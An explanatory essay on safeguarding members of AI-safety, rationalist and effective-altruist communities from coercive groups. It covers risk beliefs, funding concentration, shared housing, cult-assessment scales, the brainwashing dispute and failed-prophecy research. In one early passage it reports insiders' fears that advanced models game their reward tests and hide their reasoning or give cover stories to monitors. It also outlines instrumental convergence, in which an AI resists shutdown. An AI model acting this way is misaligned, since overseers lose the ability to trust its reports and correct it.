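# Protecting members of existential-risk research communities from coercive group dynamics

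## The communities, their beliefs and the harm at issue

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar possible causes. Advanced artificial intelligence is a newer one, and the researchers, organisations, funders and volunteers who work to prevent a catastrophe from it make up the AI safety community. Most of them do ordinary research. However, a few groups in and around the community have badly harmed people who joined them, and in several of those groups, the belief that their work might decide whether humanity survives contributed to the harm.

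### Why the danger feels near

The worry about AI starts from how developers build it. They train a modern system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so the goal it ends up pursuing may differ from the one they had in mind. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal might seek all three. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. If the system also plans and persuades better than its overseers do, they may notice the problem too late to correct it.

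The share of AI researchers who worry about existential risk depends a good deal on the question they are asked. In a 2023 survey that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses as a benchmark, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% named existential risk when asked in mid-2024 what one thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use by other people was the most common answer, at about 11%.

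These results conflict less than they seem to, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud. They suggest that people who gather around the subject are not representative of the field. The audience at the public event at Harvard gave an average estimate of about 50% before it began.

The tone among insiders sharpened during 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the "world is in peril" (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’*, 2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. They are concerned that models have become better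 at gaming the tests that reward them, and that the most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a cover story to the people monitoring them. Some insiders think engineers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot assess them individually, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the hardest safety work still lay ahead.

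AI timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed human abilities, make the risk to humanity an immediate concern. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many in the field expect superintelligent AI to disrupt or destroy humanity within a decade, if not sooner. For a 24-year-old recruit, that would be before their career is well established, and it can affect whether they finish a degree, save for a pension or have children.

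*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025) includes the recollections of Mike Blume, an early member of a shared house for young recruits. He remembered waking up tired and telling himself that the whole future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. Blume had arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. Motivated by this belief, he learned to program, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. Others who hold the same belief find that they have no skill the cause can use, so they look for any project that will accept them, and some of those projects are bad places to be.

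### Three overlapping communities

Blume's house was part of the rationalist community, the social network that grew from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of work on AI risk. Rationalists try to reason better than most people and to act on their conclusions, even odd ones. Effective altruism is a separate movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. It began largely with causes such as malaria nets and later made AI one of its chief concerns. It now supplies much of the AI safety field's staff and money.

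Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that these overlapping circles have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. In the typical route they sketch, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and takes a job at an AI company. One day she realises that the community that influenced major decisions in her life also increasingly shapes how industry, universities, the media and policy-makers think about AI.

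The communities have only partly merged, and their boundaries keep shifting. University computer science departments now do safety research too, so a growing number of newcomers may never have met a rationalist. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a wave of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. A complaints service attached to one movement may not reach people who no longer consider themselves members.

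The youth of recruits is one of several features of these communities that would interest a safeguarding officer in any sector. Effective altruism mostly draws people in during their twenties, and a person in a first job has little to compare it with.

A few funders provide most of the money for AI safety. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are partly estimates, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, roughly 70% of the bulletin's total. The next largest funder gave $60 million. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 would lower Coefficient Giving's share to a little over half, as newer funders grow. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan, and warns that one programme officer's decision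 can all but determine whether a grantee survives. Lewars advises donors professionally and declares the conflict of interest, but the bulletin's figures also show that funding is concentrated. An employee with a grievance against a well-connected director may reasonably wonder whether anyone else would fund her.

Home and work also overlap. In the autumn of 2026 MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, ran a ten-week programme based mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows received $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, and had mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Such terms let in people who could never afford Berkeley rents. They also mean that a fellow who falls out with the programme could lose housing, meals and professional introductions at the same time.

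Shared houses are common outside formal programmes. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live, date and socialise online only with each other. Funders, researchers and their partners share a handful of buildings in a few cities, so these ties are more concentrated than in academia, where colleagues also marry each other.

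Places are scarce. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer 2026 fellowship, an offer rate of 5.7%. Employers often prefer someone they already know, because they believe they don't have time to vet a stranger. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also notes the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. A negative comment made in private can therefore end a career, and a junior researcher can feel pressure from that risk even if nobody threatens her.

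All of these arrangements have innocent explanations, and most people who live under them come to no harm. Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no damage, but Brennan links one, the Zizians, to six violent deaths. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups and, as a rationalist, knew several of them socially, which made them more candid but Brennan somewhat less detached. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their dysfunction is just more interesting. Ten interviews cannot show whether such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere.

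### Terms

Five terms need fixed meanings, because everyday speech uses "cult" for nearly all of what they describe.

- *High-demand group*: a group that claims an unusually large share of its members' time, loyalty, money or private life. It need not be abusive. Blume's house, where young people lived together and trained themselves for a cause, was one.
- *Coercive group*: a high-demand group that uses pressure, dependence, isolation or deception to stop members from refusing, dissenting or leaving. A research collective would be coercive if its members agreed to shun anyone who moved out.
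- *Safeguarding*: the policies and procedures by which an organisation prevents, detects and answers harm to the people in its care or employment. A fellowship practises it when it gives every fellow a named person, outside the chain of mentors, who can act on a complaint about a mentor.
- *Dual relationship*: two roles held by one person towards another that conflict. A manager has one with a junior colleague if he also leads her "debugging", the rationalist term for guided conversation meant to find and fix someone's mental or emotional obstacles, and so learns her worst fears a week before deciding on her contract.
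- *Exit cost*: all that a person would lose by leaving a group, including income, home, visa, friends and sense of purpose. For a foreign researcher who rents a room from her employer, one letter of resignation may cost her the salary, the room and the right to stay in the country.

How hard it was to leave helps explain why former members describe the same group so differently. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who has known members of many dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that people can come away from the same organisation with very good or very bad experiences, and that a major difference is whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Someone with savings and friends elsewhere can more easily refuse an unreasonable demand than a colleague without them.

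### Overwork, abuse and control

Suppose a researcher who has not had a day off in two months asks for a week. Her manager agrees at once and her colleagues wish her a good rest, but she cancels the holiday herself because she cannot bear to lose the time. This is overwork, which can ruin her health even if nobody intends it. Belief in the danger can drive it on its own. Blume, who remembers his time in the house fondly, also thought that nobody could live that way forever without burning out.

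Suppose instead that her manager refuses, reminds her that he writes her references, and suggests she spend the week at his flat. This is abuse by an individual. It happens in universities, churches and companies, and the group around the abuser may be otherwise healthy, with members who are horrified when they find out. A former member of Black Lotus, a rationalist camp at the Burning Man festival, told Brennan that he still cherished experiences he had at the camp while its leader was away.

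In the last version, the manager has no strong view. Her housemates, who are also her colleagues, spend an evening asking her what her wish to leave reveals about her commitment, and the next month she does the same to one of them. Here the group exerts the control, and removing any one person would not end it, because the members enforce the demands on each other. People who had been at Leverage Research, an organisation close to the rationalist community, insisted to Brennan that there had been no single wrongdoer.

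These harms often occur together. An exhausted person judges badly and resists less, and an abuser is safer in a group that treats complaints as a threat to the mission. But the harms need different remedies. Shorter hours will not stop a predatory mentor, and dismissing the mentor will not stop housemates from policing each other. Calling an overworked office a cult also does harm. Brennan found that members of groups with a bad reputation among rationalists had to spend parties defending or apologising for their group, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people outside it.

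### When a true alarm and a manipulative one sound alike

People can manipulate others with beliefs they sincerely hold. In December 2026, a research director could say "We may have three years, and every month counts" in good faith and point to what the companies' own staff are saying. Another director could say it to keep an employee from visiting her family, and may believe it just as firmly.

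The person handling a complaint cannot start by establishing whether the belief is true. Researchers who have spent years on the question give probabilities from close to zero to well over half, and a decision about a mentor or a shared house has to be made within the week. A safeguard that assumed the danger was imaginary would also lose the trust of the people it was meant to protect, nearly all of whom think the danger is real.

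Even if AI may kill everyone, it does not follow that a member must not take leave. That conclusion also requires that the project reduces the danger, that her extra week of work makes a difference to the project, and that she has no right to refuse even if it does. Someone can fully accept the risk and still reject all three claims. Fire brigades and emergency departments face real deaths daily, and they still have shift rotas and complaints procedures.

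Taken at face value, the argument that extinction risk makes even a small delay worse than any harm to one employee can justify whatever the speaker wants. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded some followers that he was a genius held back only by depression, so no amount of their time, money or care was too much to give to curing him. The same argument could be made for a vaccine programme, so listeners can't use it to tell such a programme from one man's comfort. Harming employees also hinders the effort to prevent extinction, because the field, which MATS describes as short of talent, needs the people it has.

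An organisation can stay neutral about AI risk without ignoring belief altogether. Most of Brennan's interviewees said that ideas were the core of the trouble in their groups, and that isolation had made it worse. The ideas mostly concerned how minds work, whom to trust and what one may do to other people. The interviewees took pains to reject the view, held by many academics, that an abusive group's doctrines are secondary, a cover for sleep deprivation, isolation or a leader's tricks. An organisation can leave its members' estimates of extinction risk alone and still step in when someone concludes from them that a colleague must not be allowed to go home.

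## Telling a coercive group from a demanding one

Clinicians, researchers and former members have produced several tools for recognising coercive groups. They based them on the experiences of very different people, among them released prisoners, ex-members of new religions and women with violent partners. Anyone applying these tools to a research community needs to know where each came from, because an item that suits a prison or a church may fit a laboratory badly.

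### Where the tools come from

In the mid-1950s the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people in Hong Kong who had gone through "thought reform" in communist China, a programme of confession, criticism and study meant to replace a person's convictions. Twenty-five were Westerners, mostly former prisoners, and fifteen were Chinese who had fled. Lifton drew eight themes from their accounts and offered them in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) as criteria "against which any environment may be judged".

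- *Milieu control*: the group controls what members read and hear, and whom they talk to.
- *Mystical manipulation*: leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous, and present them as signs of a higher purpose.
- *Demand for purity*: members must strive for a perfection that nobody can reach, and feel guilty when they fall short.
- *Cult of confession*: members disclose private faults, and the disclosures give others a hold over them.
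- *Sacred science*: members may not question the doctrine, which also passes for exact science.
- *Loading the language*: stock phrases close a discussion before it has begun.
- *Doctrine over person*: when a member's own experience contradicts the doctrine, she must conclude that the experience is wrong.
- *Dispensing of existence*: the group decides whose life counts, and outsiders or leavers may not.

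Lifton did not limit the themes to religion, and Janja Lalich's *How Cults Manipulate a Person’s Thinking and Behavior* repeats his remark that even a scientific organisation can turn into "little more than an exclusive cult". But loaded language and sacred science are weak evidence of coercion in a research group, because every technical field has jargon and a body of theory that newcomers struggle to challenge. Doctrine over person is stronger evidence, as when a researcher says she is exhausted and her colleagues answer that nobody who truly understood the danger would be.

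Lifton's themes have been public for decades. In a later preface to *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, he recalled hearing that "deprogrammers", whom families hired to talk recruits out of cults, were using his chapter. He then heard that cult leaders were studying it too, ostensibly to show that their groups did not fit the themes. A director who knows the themes can likewise write policies that match none of them.

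Steven Hassan learned about Lifton's criteria during his own deprogramming. In 1974, when he was 19, recruiters for Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church approached him without saying they belonged to a religious group. He worked 18 to 21 hours a day for no pay until he fell asleep at the wheel of a fundraising van. In *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, Hassan (2021) traces his model to that experience, his interviews with hundreds of former members, and the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the strain people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. BITE stands for behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Hassan took the other three components from Festinger's theory and added information because recruits had so often joined on false information.

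The full model has well over a hundred items. *BITE model* (2023), a summary from Hassan's organisation, Freedom of Mind, says that not every group uses all of them but that some are universal, including deception, training members to distrust critics and former members, and making members afraid to question or leave. These universal items apply better to a research setting than those about diet or dress.

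The International Cultic Studies Association, a network of researchers, clinicians, former members and families, has a shorter checklist. In *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups*, Langone (2015) revises a list he first presented in the 1990s. He credits colleagues with many of the revisions, so the list condenses practitioners' experience rather than the results of a statistical study. The Parliament of Victoria's copy of the list has fifteen items and a warning that they are not a "cult scale". One of the list's examples of elitism is a belief that the group has a special mission to save humanity, which would apply to many AI safety organisations.

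Janja Lalich, the sociologist who supplied that copy, has also tried to explain why members stay. In *Bounded Choice* (2004) she compared a radical political group she had belonged to with Heaven's Gate, a group whose members killed themselves together in 1997. Her theory has four parts: a leader's charismatic authority, a belief system that promises total transformation, formal rules with penalties, and informal pressure from peers. Once these reinforce each other, a member still makes choices and may reason carefully, but every option she can accept keeps her in the group. If she believes that only her team can prevent extinction, she can consider leaving honestly and conclude that it would mean letting everyone die. An advantage of Lalich's account is that it doesn't assume the member has lost the ability to think. It's harder to use as a test, because an outsider can't easily see which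 options a person finds acceptable.

Evan Stark, a sociologist and forensic social worker, had worked with abused women for decades when he wrote *Coercive Control* (2007). He argued that courts missed most of the harm in abusive relationships because they counted assaults. A man who checks his partner's phone, holds her money, sets rules for the housework and drives off her friends can take away her liberty with little violence. Stark therefore looked for a pattern of intimidation, isolation and control, whether or not anyone was injured. Several countries have since made such conduct a crime.

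Stark's approach doesn't require a theory of belief, so it suits a community whose beliefs an investigator may share. But it assumes one perpetrator and one victim. The Parliament of Victoria committee report *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026) concludes that groups work differently, because authority can be spread among members and someone who enforces the rules may later suffer under them.

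### Measuring psychological abuse in groups

In *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale* (1994), Chambers, Langone and colleagues asked 308 former members of 101 groups to rate how well each of 112 statements described their group. They used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together, and kept 28 statements, seven each on compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Each statement scores from 1 to 5, so a group's total can range from 28 to 140.

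Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently respondents who agree with one item in a scale tend to agree with the others. It was .81 for the whole scale and between .70 and .81 for the four parts. These values are adequate for research, the only use the scale's developers recommended. A good alpha is not evidence that a strict but harmless group would score low.

The sample can't supply that evidence either. Chambers and his co-authors posted about 800 questionnaires, mainly to networks of former cult members and to people who educate the public about cults, and got roughly 35% back. Most respondents had already asked one of two anti-cult organisations for information. People hurt by a group are more likely to seek out such a network than people who drifted away, and they will learn its vocabulary there. The researchers asked respondents whether "the group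 uses coercive persuasion and mind control", a statement they can endorse only if they already accept the theory.

Chambers and colleagues defended sampling only victims by arguing that victims know most about abuse. They also argued that answers vary less in such a sample, so the scale should perform better once other people take it. This is a fair defence of the scale as a description of abuse. But the sample included no members of ordinary groups, so the scale's ability to separate abusive groups from merely strict ones remained a prediction.

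Hassan's test of the BITE model had a larger sample but much the same problem. He recruited 1,044 people through his own websites and social media accounts and through online forums for former Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses, Scientologists and multi-level marketers. About 83% called themselves former members of a high-control group, and 71% had grown up in their group, so they are a poor match for a graduate who joins a research collective at 24. Hassan reports an alpha of .98 in one place and .93 in another, but alpha tends to rise with the number of items, so a high value is unsurprising for a survey with 132.

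Hassan's analysis found one factor that mattered, which he named authoritarian control and which explained 35% of the variation in answers. If the four parts of BITE (control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion) were separate things, the analysis should have found four factors. BITE is therefore best read as a way of organising questions rather than as a list of four distinct conditions. Bitter Winter's *The Truth, Please, About Steven Hassan. 1. The BITE Model as Pseudoscience* objects that people who already thought themselves victims were bound to confirm the model. The magazine defends new religious movements against their critics, but Hassan partly agrees on this point. He lists sample bias as an open question and asks how the model's falsifiability could be tested.

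Researchers in Spain have done the most to improve on this. To define group psychological abuse, Rodríguez-Carballeira, Saldaña and colleagues first had 31 experts judge a list of abusive strategies and rank them by severity. They defined it as the sustained use of such strategies to subjugate a person. One ugly meeting doesn't count, because the abuse must continue over time. The aim of subjugation is a difficult requirement, since housemates who police each other's commitment may think they are helping.

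*Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale* (Saldaña, Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues, 2017) tested a new questionnaire on 138 self-identified former members of abusive groups. Scores agreed with an earlier measure of group abusiveness, and respondents who had sought counselling after leaving reported more abuse. We would expect both findings if the scale is valid, but also if distressed people remember their groups more negatively.

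*Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* (Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira, 2023) added a comparison group. Its 1,480 respondents had all left a group of some kind; 946 were victims of abuse and 534 were not. Researchers can therefore test whether a scale distinguishes victims from non-victims. The design still depends on people's memories of groups they have left. Current members of coercive groups, whom a safeguarding officer would most want to identify, remain nearly absent from the research. Only about 4% of Hassan's respondents said they were current members.

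### The dispute over brainwashing

An older argument about whether groups can change people's minds against their will underlies the scales. The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer, who had studied American soldiers after their captivity in Korea and later interviewed many former cult members, thought that they could. In *The process of brainwashing*, she lists half a dozen names for the process and suggests that "brainwashing" and "exploitative persuasion" describe it best. In her view, a group could do this without locking anyone in. It could control recruits' time and surroundings, make them feel powerless, reward the new identity and punish the old one, all in steps so small that recruits never noticed where they were being led.

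In the 1980s the American Psychological Association asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987 the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology rejected the task force's report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed critical approach. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, so its decision was not a ruling that brainwashing does not exist, although some writers cite it as one.

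The best-known evidence against Singer came from the British sociologist Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She followed about 1,000 people who had attended one of its residential workshops in 1979. About 90% had no further involvement, 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later, so any technique the church had for overriding the will rarely worked. Barker concluded that recruits had weighed what the church offered against their own hopes and circumstances, as people do when they join any group.

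Data from the opposing camp also lend her some support. In the sample that Chambers and colleagues drew from ex-member networks, 60% had left without counselling or other formal help. Hassan's respondents most often said they had become disillusioned through being a member (40%) or had found information on the internet (28%), while fewer than 2% credited counselling.

Critics of Barker reply that a low success rate is weak evidence about what happens to the few who stay. Most people delete a fraudulent email, but those who answer it can still lose their savings. The critics also point to deception, as when Hassan accepted an invitation to an estate in upstate New York and could not evaluate the religion because nobody had mentioned it. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki offers a different reply. According to Hassan, Zablocki saw brainwashing as something groups do to keep members, and proposed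 studying it through how hard it is to leave. Barker's workshop figures mostly concern recruitment, so they don't address much of this argument. They do count against part of it, because about half of those who joined for more than a week had left within two years.

Mental health professionals and sociologists disagree partly because they meet different people. According to Psychiatric Times' *Clinical update cults*, mental health professionals may be more comfortable with the word "cult" because they are more likely to see people who were harmed. A sociologist who attends a group's workshop also meets the nine in ten attendees who went home.

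The dispute continues. The Victorian inquiry, which reported in July 2026, avoided the word "cult" and recommended a new offence of group-based coercion. In a critical essay, *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle*, the religion scholar Doherty (2026) calls group-based coercion a new name for "cultic brainwashing". Almost 95% of respondents to the inquiry's questionnaire reported psychological harm, but only 317 people answered it. Doherty considers the survey unsound, though he accepts that some of the allegations of abuse have substance. In *Victorian Inquiry into Cults*, Freedom for Faith fears that a definition based on high demands will come to cover mainstream religions.

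A safeguarding officer can do the job without settling any of this. Suppose an employee signs over her savings to a research collective. After 40 years, psychologists still can't say whether the members of such a group overpower a person's will or merely persuade her. But the officer can find out whether they told the employee what the money was for, what happened when she objected, and whether she can get it back. Those facts matter on either theory.

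### A residency, a monastery and a start-up

The Victorian committee similarly proposed three signs of a safe group: people join voluntarily and know what they are joining, they can express doubt without punishment or rejection, and they can leave without significant loss. The committee calls these signs reliable, but it derived them largely from the testimony of people harmed by groups, so they are worth testing on groups that are demanding but mostly harmless.

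The table applies shortened items from the International Cultic Studies Association's checklist to an American medical residency, a Catholic monastery and an invented start-up. In the start-up, seven people build AI safety software in a house that the founder rents and sublets to them.

| Checklist item | Medical residency | Monastery | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes an inordinate amount of time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
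| Members live or socialise mainly with each other | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Has an exalted mission | Saving lives | Serving God | Preventing extinction |
| Members give up earlier personal goals | Many postpone them | Yes | Yes |
| Leaders rule on members' private lives | Rarely | Yes, including dress and marriage | The founder discourages dating outsiders |
| Leaders punish dissent | Some do, but residents can complain outside the hospital | Monks vow obedience, but can appeal outside the house | An engineer who doubted the plan lost her project |
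| The leader answers to nobody | No | No | Yes |
| Members fear reprisals if they leave | They fear for their careers | Not normally | Housemates cut off the last person who left |

The top four rows don't help tell these groups apart. All three groups take up much of their members' lives for a cause, and a monastery has stricter rules on dress and marriage than most coercive groups. An assessor who used only the first five rows would worry more about the monks than about the engineers.

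The monastery looks less coercive once the assessor asks how people enter it and who supervises it. Canon law, the internal law of the Catholic Church, requires at least a year as a novice and then at least three years under temporary vows before anyone takes vows for life, so a monk knows what he is joining by then. The same law forbids superiors to press members to reveal their conscience to them, so the man who assigns the work should not also be extracting confessions. Catholic authorities have nonetheless concealed serious abuse for decades despite such rules. Doherty treats a former Carmelite nun's appearance before the inquiry as a sign that its scope was too broad. But a convent can also be coercive, and an inquiry can find out whether a particular one was only by asking how the people who ran it behaved.

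The residency fits the committee's third sign, yet few people would call a hospital a coercive group. A junior doctor who resigns halfway may have large debts and no easy way to finish her training elsewhere, so she cannot leave without significant loss. These losses mostly follow from the structure of medical training, and her supervisors did not create them to keep her there. A supervisor who threatens to ruin her references unless she stays is coercing her, because he is adding a further loss to stop her from leaving. The ordinary losses also deserve attention because they make such a threat effective, and an organisation can reduce them before anyone has done anything wrong.

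In the start-up, the signs of coercion are the lost project, the absence of anyone above the founder, and the shunning of the person who left. The group would no longer be coercive if the tenants held their own leases, an outside director heard complaints, the engineer who doubted the plan argued her case at the Monday meeting and lost, and the man who left in March still came to dinner. The seven would still work 80 hours a week and believe they were preventing extinction, and they might well burn out.

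Deceiving recruits is another of these signs, although the association's list touches on it only indirectly. An assessor can check for it by comparing what the founder told recruits about hours, housing and pay with what they found when they joined. For the other signs, the most useful witnesses are the people who left most recently and anyone who openly opposed the leader and stayed. If a sizeable group has no such dissenter, it is worth asking why.

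### What a checklist can be used for

Even a good checklist will mostly flag harmless groups if coercive ones are rare. Suppose that in a hypothetical community, 5 out of 100 groups are coercive, and a checklist correctly flags 80% of these but also wrongly flags 15% of the rest. It would flag 4 coercive groups and about 14 harmless ones.

- Coercive groups flagged: 80% of 5, which is 4.
- Other groups flagged: 15% of 95, which is about 14.
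- Total flagged: about 18, of which 4, or 22%, are coercive.

A funder who cut off all 18 flagged groups would punish about fourteen harmless ones and miss one coercive group. The wrongly flagged groups would probably be the most intense ones, which in AI safety may include some that do valuable work. A bad reputation also isolates a group's members, as Brennan found among rationalists, so a false alarm can make coercion more likely in a healthy group.

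A flag from the same checklist is much more reliable where there is already a reason for concern, because more of the groups being checked are coercive. Suppose an officer applies it only to groups about which she has received a credible complaint, and 40 in 100 of those are coercive. It flags 32 of the 40 and 9 of the other 60, so 78% of the flagged groups are coercive. It also misses 8 coercive groups, so she cannot use a low score to dismiss a complaint.

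This is a reason not to screen every shared house or small organisation with a questionnaire and act on the score. A checklist is more useful for choosing questions once somebody has raised a concern, and an investigator should give far more weight to the answers about dissent, outside accountability, deception and exit than to those about hours or zeal. A group can also answer the checklist each year and compare its answers with the previous year's, which reveals drift without a cut-off score.

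Members may get the most from such a list. About a dozen of the people who filled in the 1994 questionnaire contacted the researchers unprompted, and Chambers and colleagues were most struck by how many said it had helped them understand what had happened to them. Most of them asked for extra copies to give to friends who had also left. Someone still in a group can use a list in the same way, to notice that she has stopped seeing her sister or that nobody has disagreed with the director since spring, and then discuss it with someone outside the group.

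## When the expectation of catastrophe makes a group dangerous

People have expected the end of the world many times, and very few of the groups they formed have killed anyone. Hall (2001), in *Religion and Violence*, judges that the vast majority of utopian religious groups never commit to violence, and that most stay peaceful even when the authorities repress them. Expecting a catastrophe therefore can't be enough to make a group dangerous. To find the other conditions, researchers have studied how believers behave after a predicted date passes and the histories of the few groups that killed.

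### When the date passes

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told her followers that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on 21 December. She said flying saucers would rescue the believers the day before. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, read about the prediction in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. Their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), became one of the best-known studies in social psychology.

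The 1956 study *When Prophecy Fails* tested a theory about what people do when events refute a belief. The theory applies to a person who holds a belief with deep conviction, has acted on it in ways that are hard to undo, and has other believers around her. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute, and events must undeniably refute it. Under these five conditions, the theory predicted that she would keep the belief and try harder than before to convert others. Giving it up would mean admitting that she had sacrificed her job or her marriage for nothing, and every new convert would make the failure easier to bear.

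The book reports this outcome. No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been avoiding reporters began to telephone them. Most followers who had waited apart from the group lost their belief.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly disputes nearly all of this. He read Festinger's newly unsealed research notes and the flying-saucer magazines of the time, and found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, none of the fifty or more editors who received an announcement in August published it, but one magazine printed it in September. The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over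 an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the psychologists placed this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, she spent an hour and a half explaining it to an Air Force sergeant, and they presented this as an example of new zeal.

The researchers also changed what they were studying. Martin took Riecken for a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry, and he played along. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. He told Charles Laughead, a physician and one of her two most important followers, that he was struggling with his faith. Laughead reassured him, and Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Another observer faked messages from space and helped to stop an inquiry into the welfare of Laughead's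 children. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* puts the researchers and their observers at a third of the membership, so nobody can know how the group would have behaved without them.

Belief in the prophecy didn't last either. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and her group dissolved. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of her later teachings. His evidence on the recruiting and the deception is strong, but his conclusion that "belief died" is true only of this one prediction, because Martin and the Laugheads went on seeking messages from aliens for years. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how that commitment deepened, and doubted that the original study's flaws damage the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly thinks.

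Laughead had just lost his job at a university health centre for promoting Martin's teachings when he spoke to Riecken. "I've cut every bridge," he said. "I've turned my back on the world." He added that he could not afford to doubt. Riecken had prompted him, so the speech is poor evidence for Festinger's theory, but it is still useful to safeguarding officers as a good first-hand description of how the things a member has given up make it hard to leave.

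Other researchers mostly did not find the burst of recruiting. Kelly cites a study of Pentecostals who showed no new drive to find converts after a predicted catastrophe did not come. Another study found that a Baha'i group shrank and lost conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt their efforts to win converts.

Scholars disagree about how often groups survive a failed prophecy. Influential reviews by J. Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999 concluded that many do. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find, and that even in the published cases the group most often ended. He also argues that groups fare better after a failed prediction if they based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on a leader's private revelations.

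When a catastrophe doesn't happen by the predicted date, members are more likely to leave the group than to become fanatical. If a research collective has told its members that everything will be decided by 2028, some of them may need jobs and housing in 2029.

### Three types of group, and the part opponents play

Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religions, studies millennial groups, which expect that the faithful will soon pass together into a state of salvation, on earth or in heaven. Most of these groups do no harm. In *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, Wessinger (2024) sorts the groups involved in violence into three types, according to their situation when the violence happened.

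- *Assaulted group*: citizens or police see the group as a threat and attack it. The Mormons were one in 1844, when a mob broke into an Illinois jail and lynched their leader, Joseph Smith.
- *Fragile group*: internal trouble and outside pressure together endanger the goal that matters most to the members, which Wessinger calls their ultimate concern. They turn to violence, against outsiders or each other, to stop it from failing.
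- *Revolutionary group*: members believe they must fight to bring the new world about. Wessinger puts al-Qaeda here, and thinks that this type can cause the most deaths.

A group can change type within weeks. In February 1993 federal agents raided the Branch Davidians, a Christian group near Waco, Texas, and ten people died in the shooting. A 51-day siege followed. In its first 24 days, negotiators persuaded 21 children and 14 adults to come out. But each time adults left, a separate FBI team punished those who remained, for instance by cutting off the electricity or blasting them with noise. Wessinger argues that this discouraged others from leaving and strengthened their faith in their leader, David Koresh, whose prophecies seemed to be coming true. Seventy-six people died on the last day. Wessinger thinks the group probably changed from assaulted to fragile in its final minutes, though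 this is conjecture. A special counsel's inquiry in 2000 held Koresh and some of his followers responsible for the deaths.

The sociologist John R. Hall explains such endings as the result of a conflict that both sides escalate. A group expects persecution. Relatives, former members, reporters or officials then act against it, often for good reasons, and the leader presents their action as proof that he was right. The group shuts out outsiders, which alarms its opponents further. Hall points out that people on each side can act sensibly and still reach an outcome none of them wanted. In *Apocalypse Observed* (2000), Hall, Schuyler and Trinh compared five groups and concluded that violence depends on how society responds to a group as well as on the group's beliefs and leaders.

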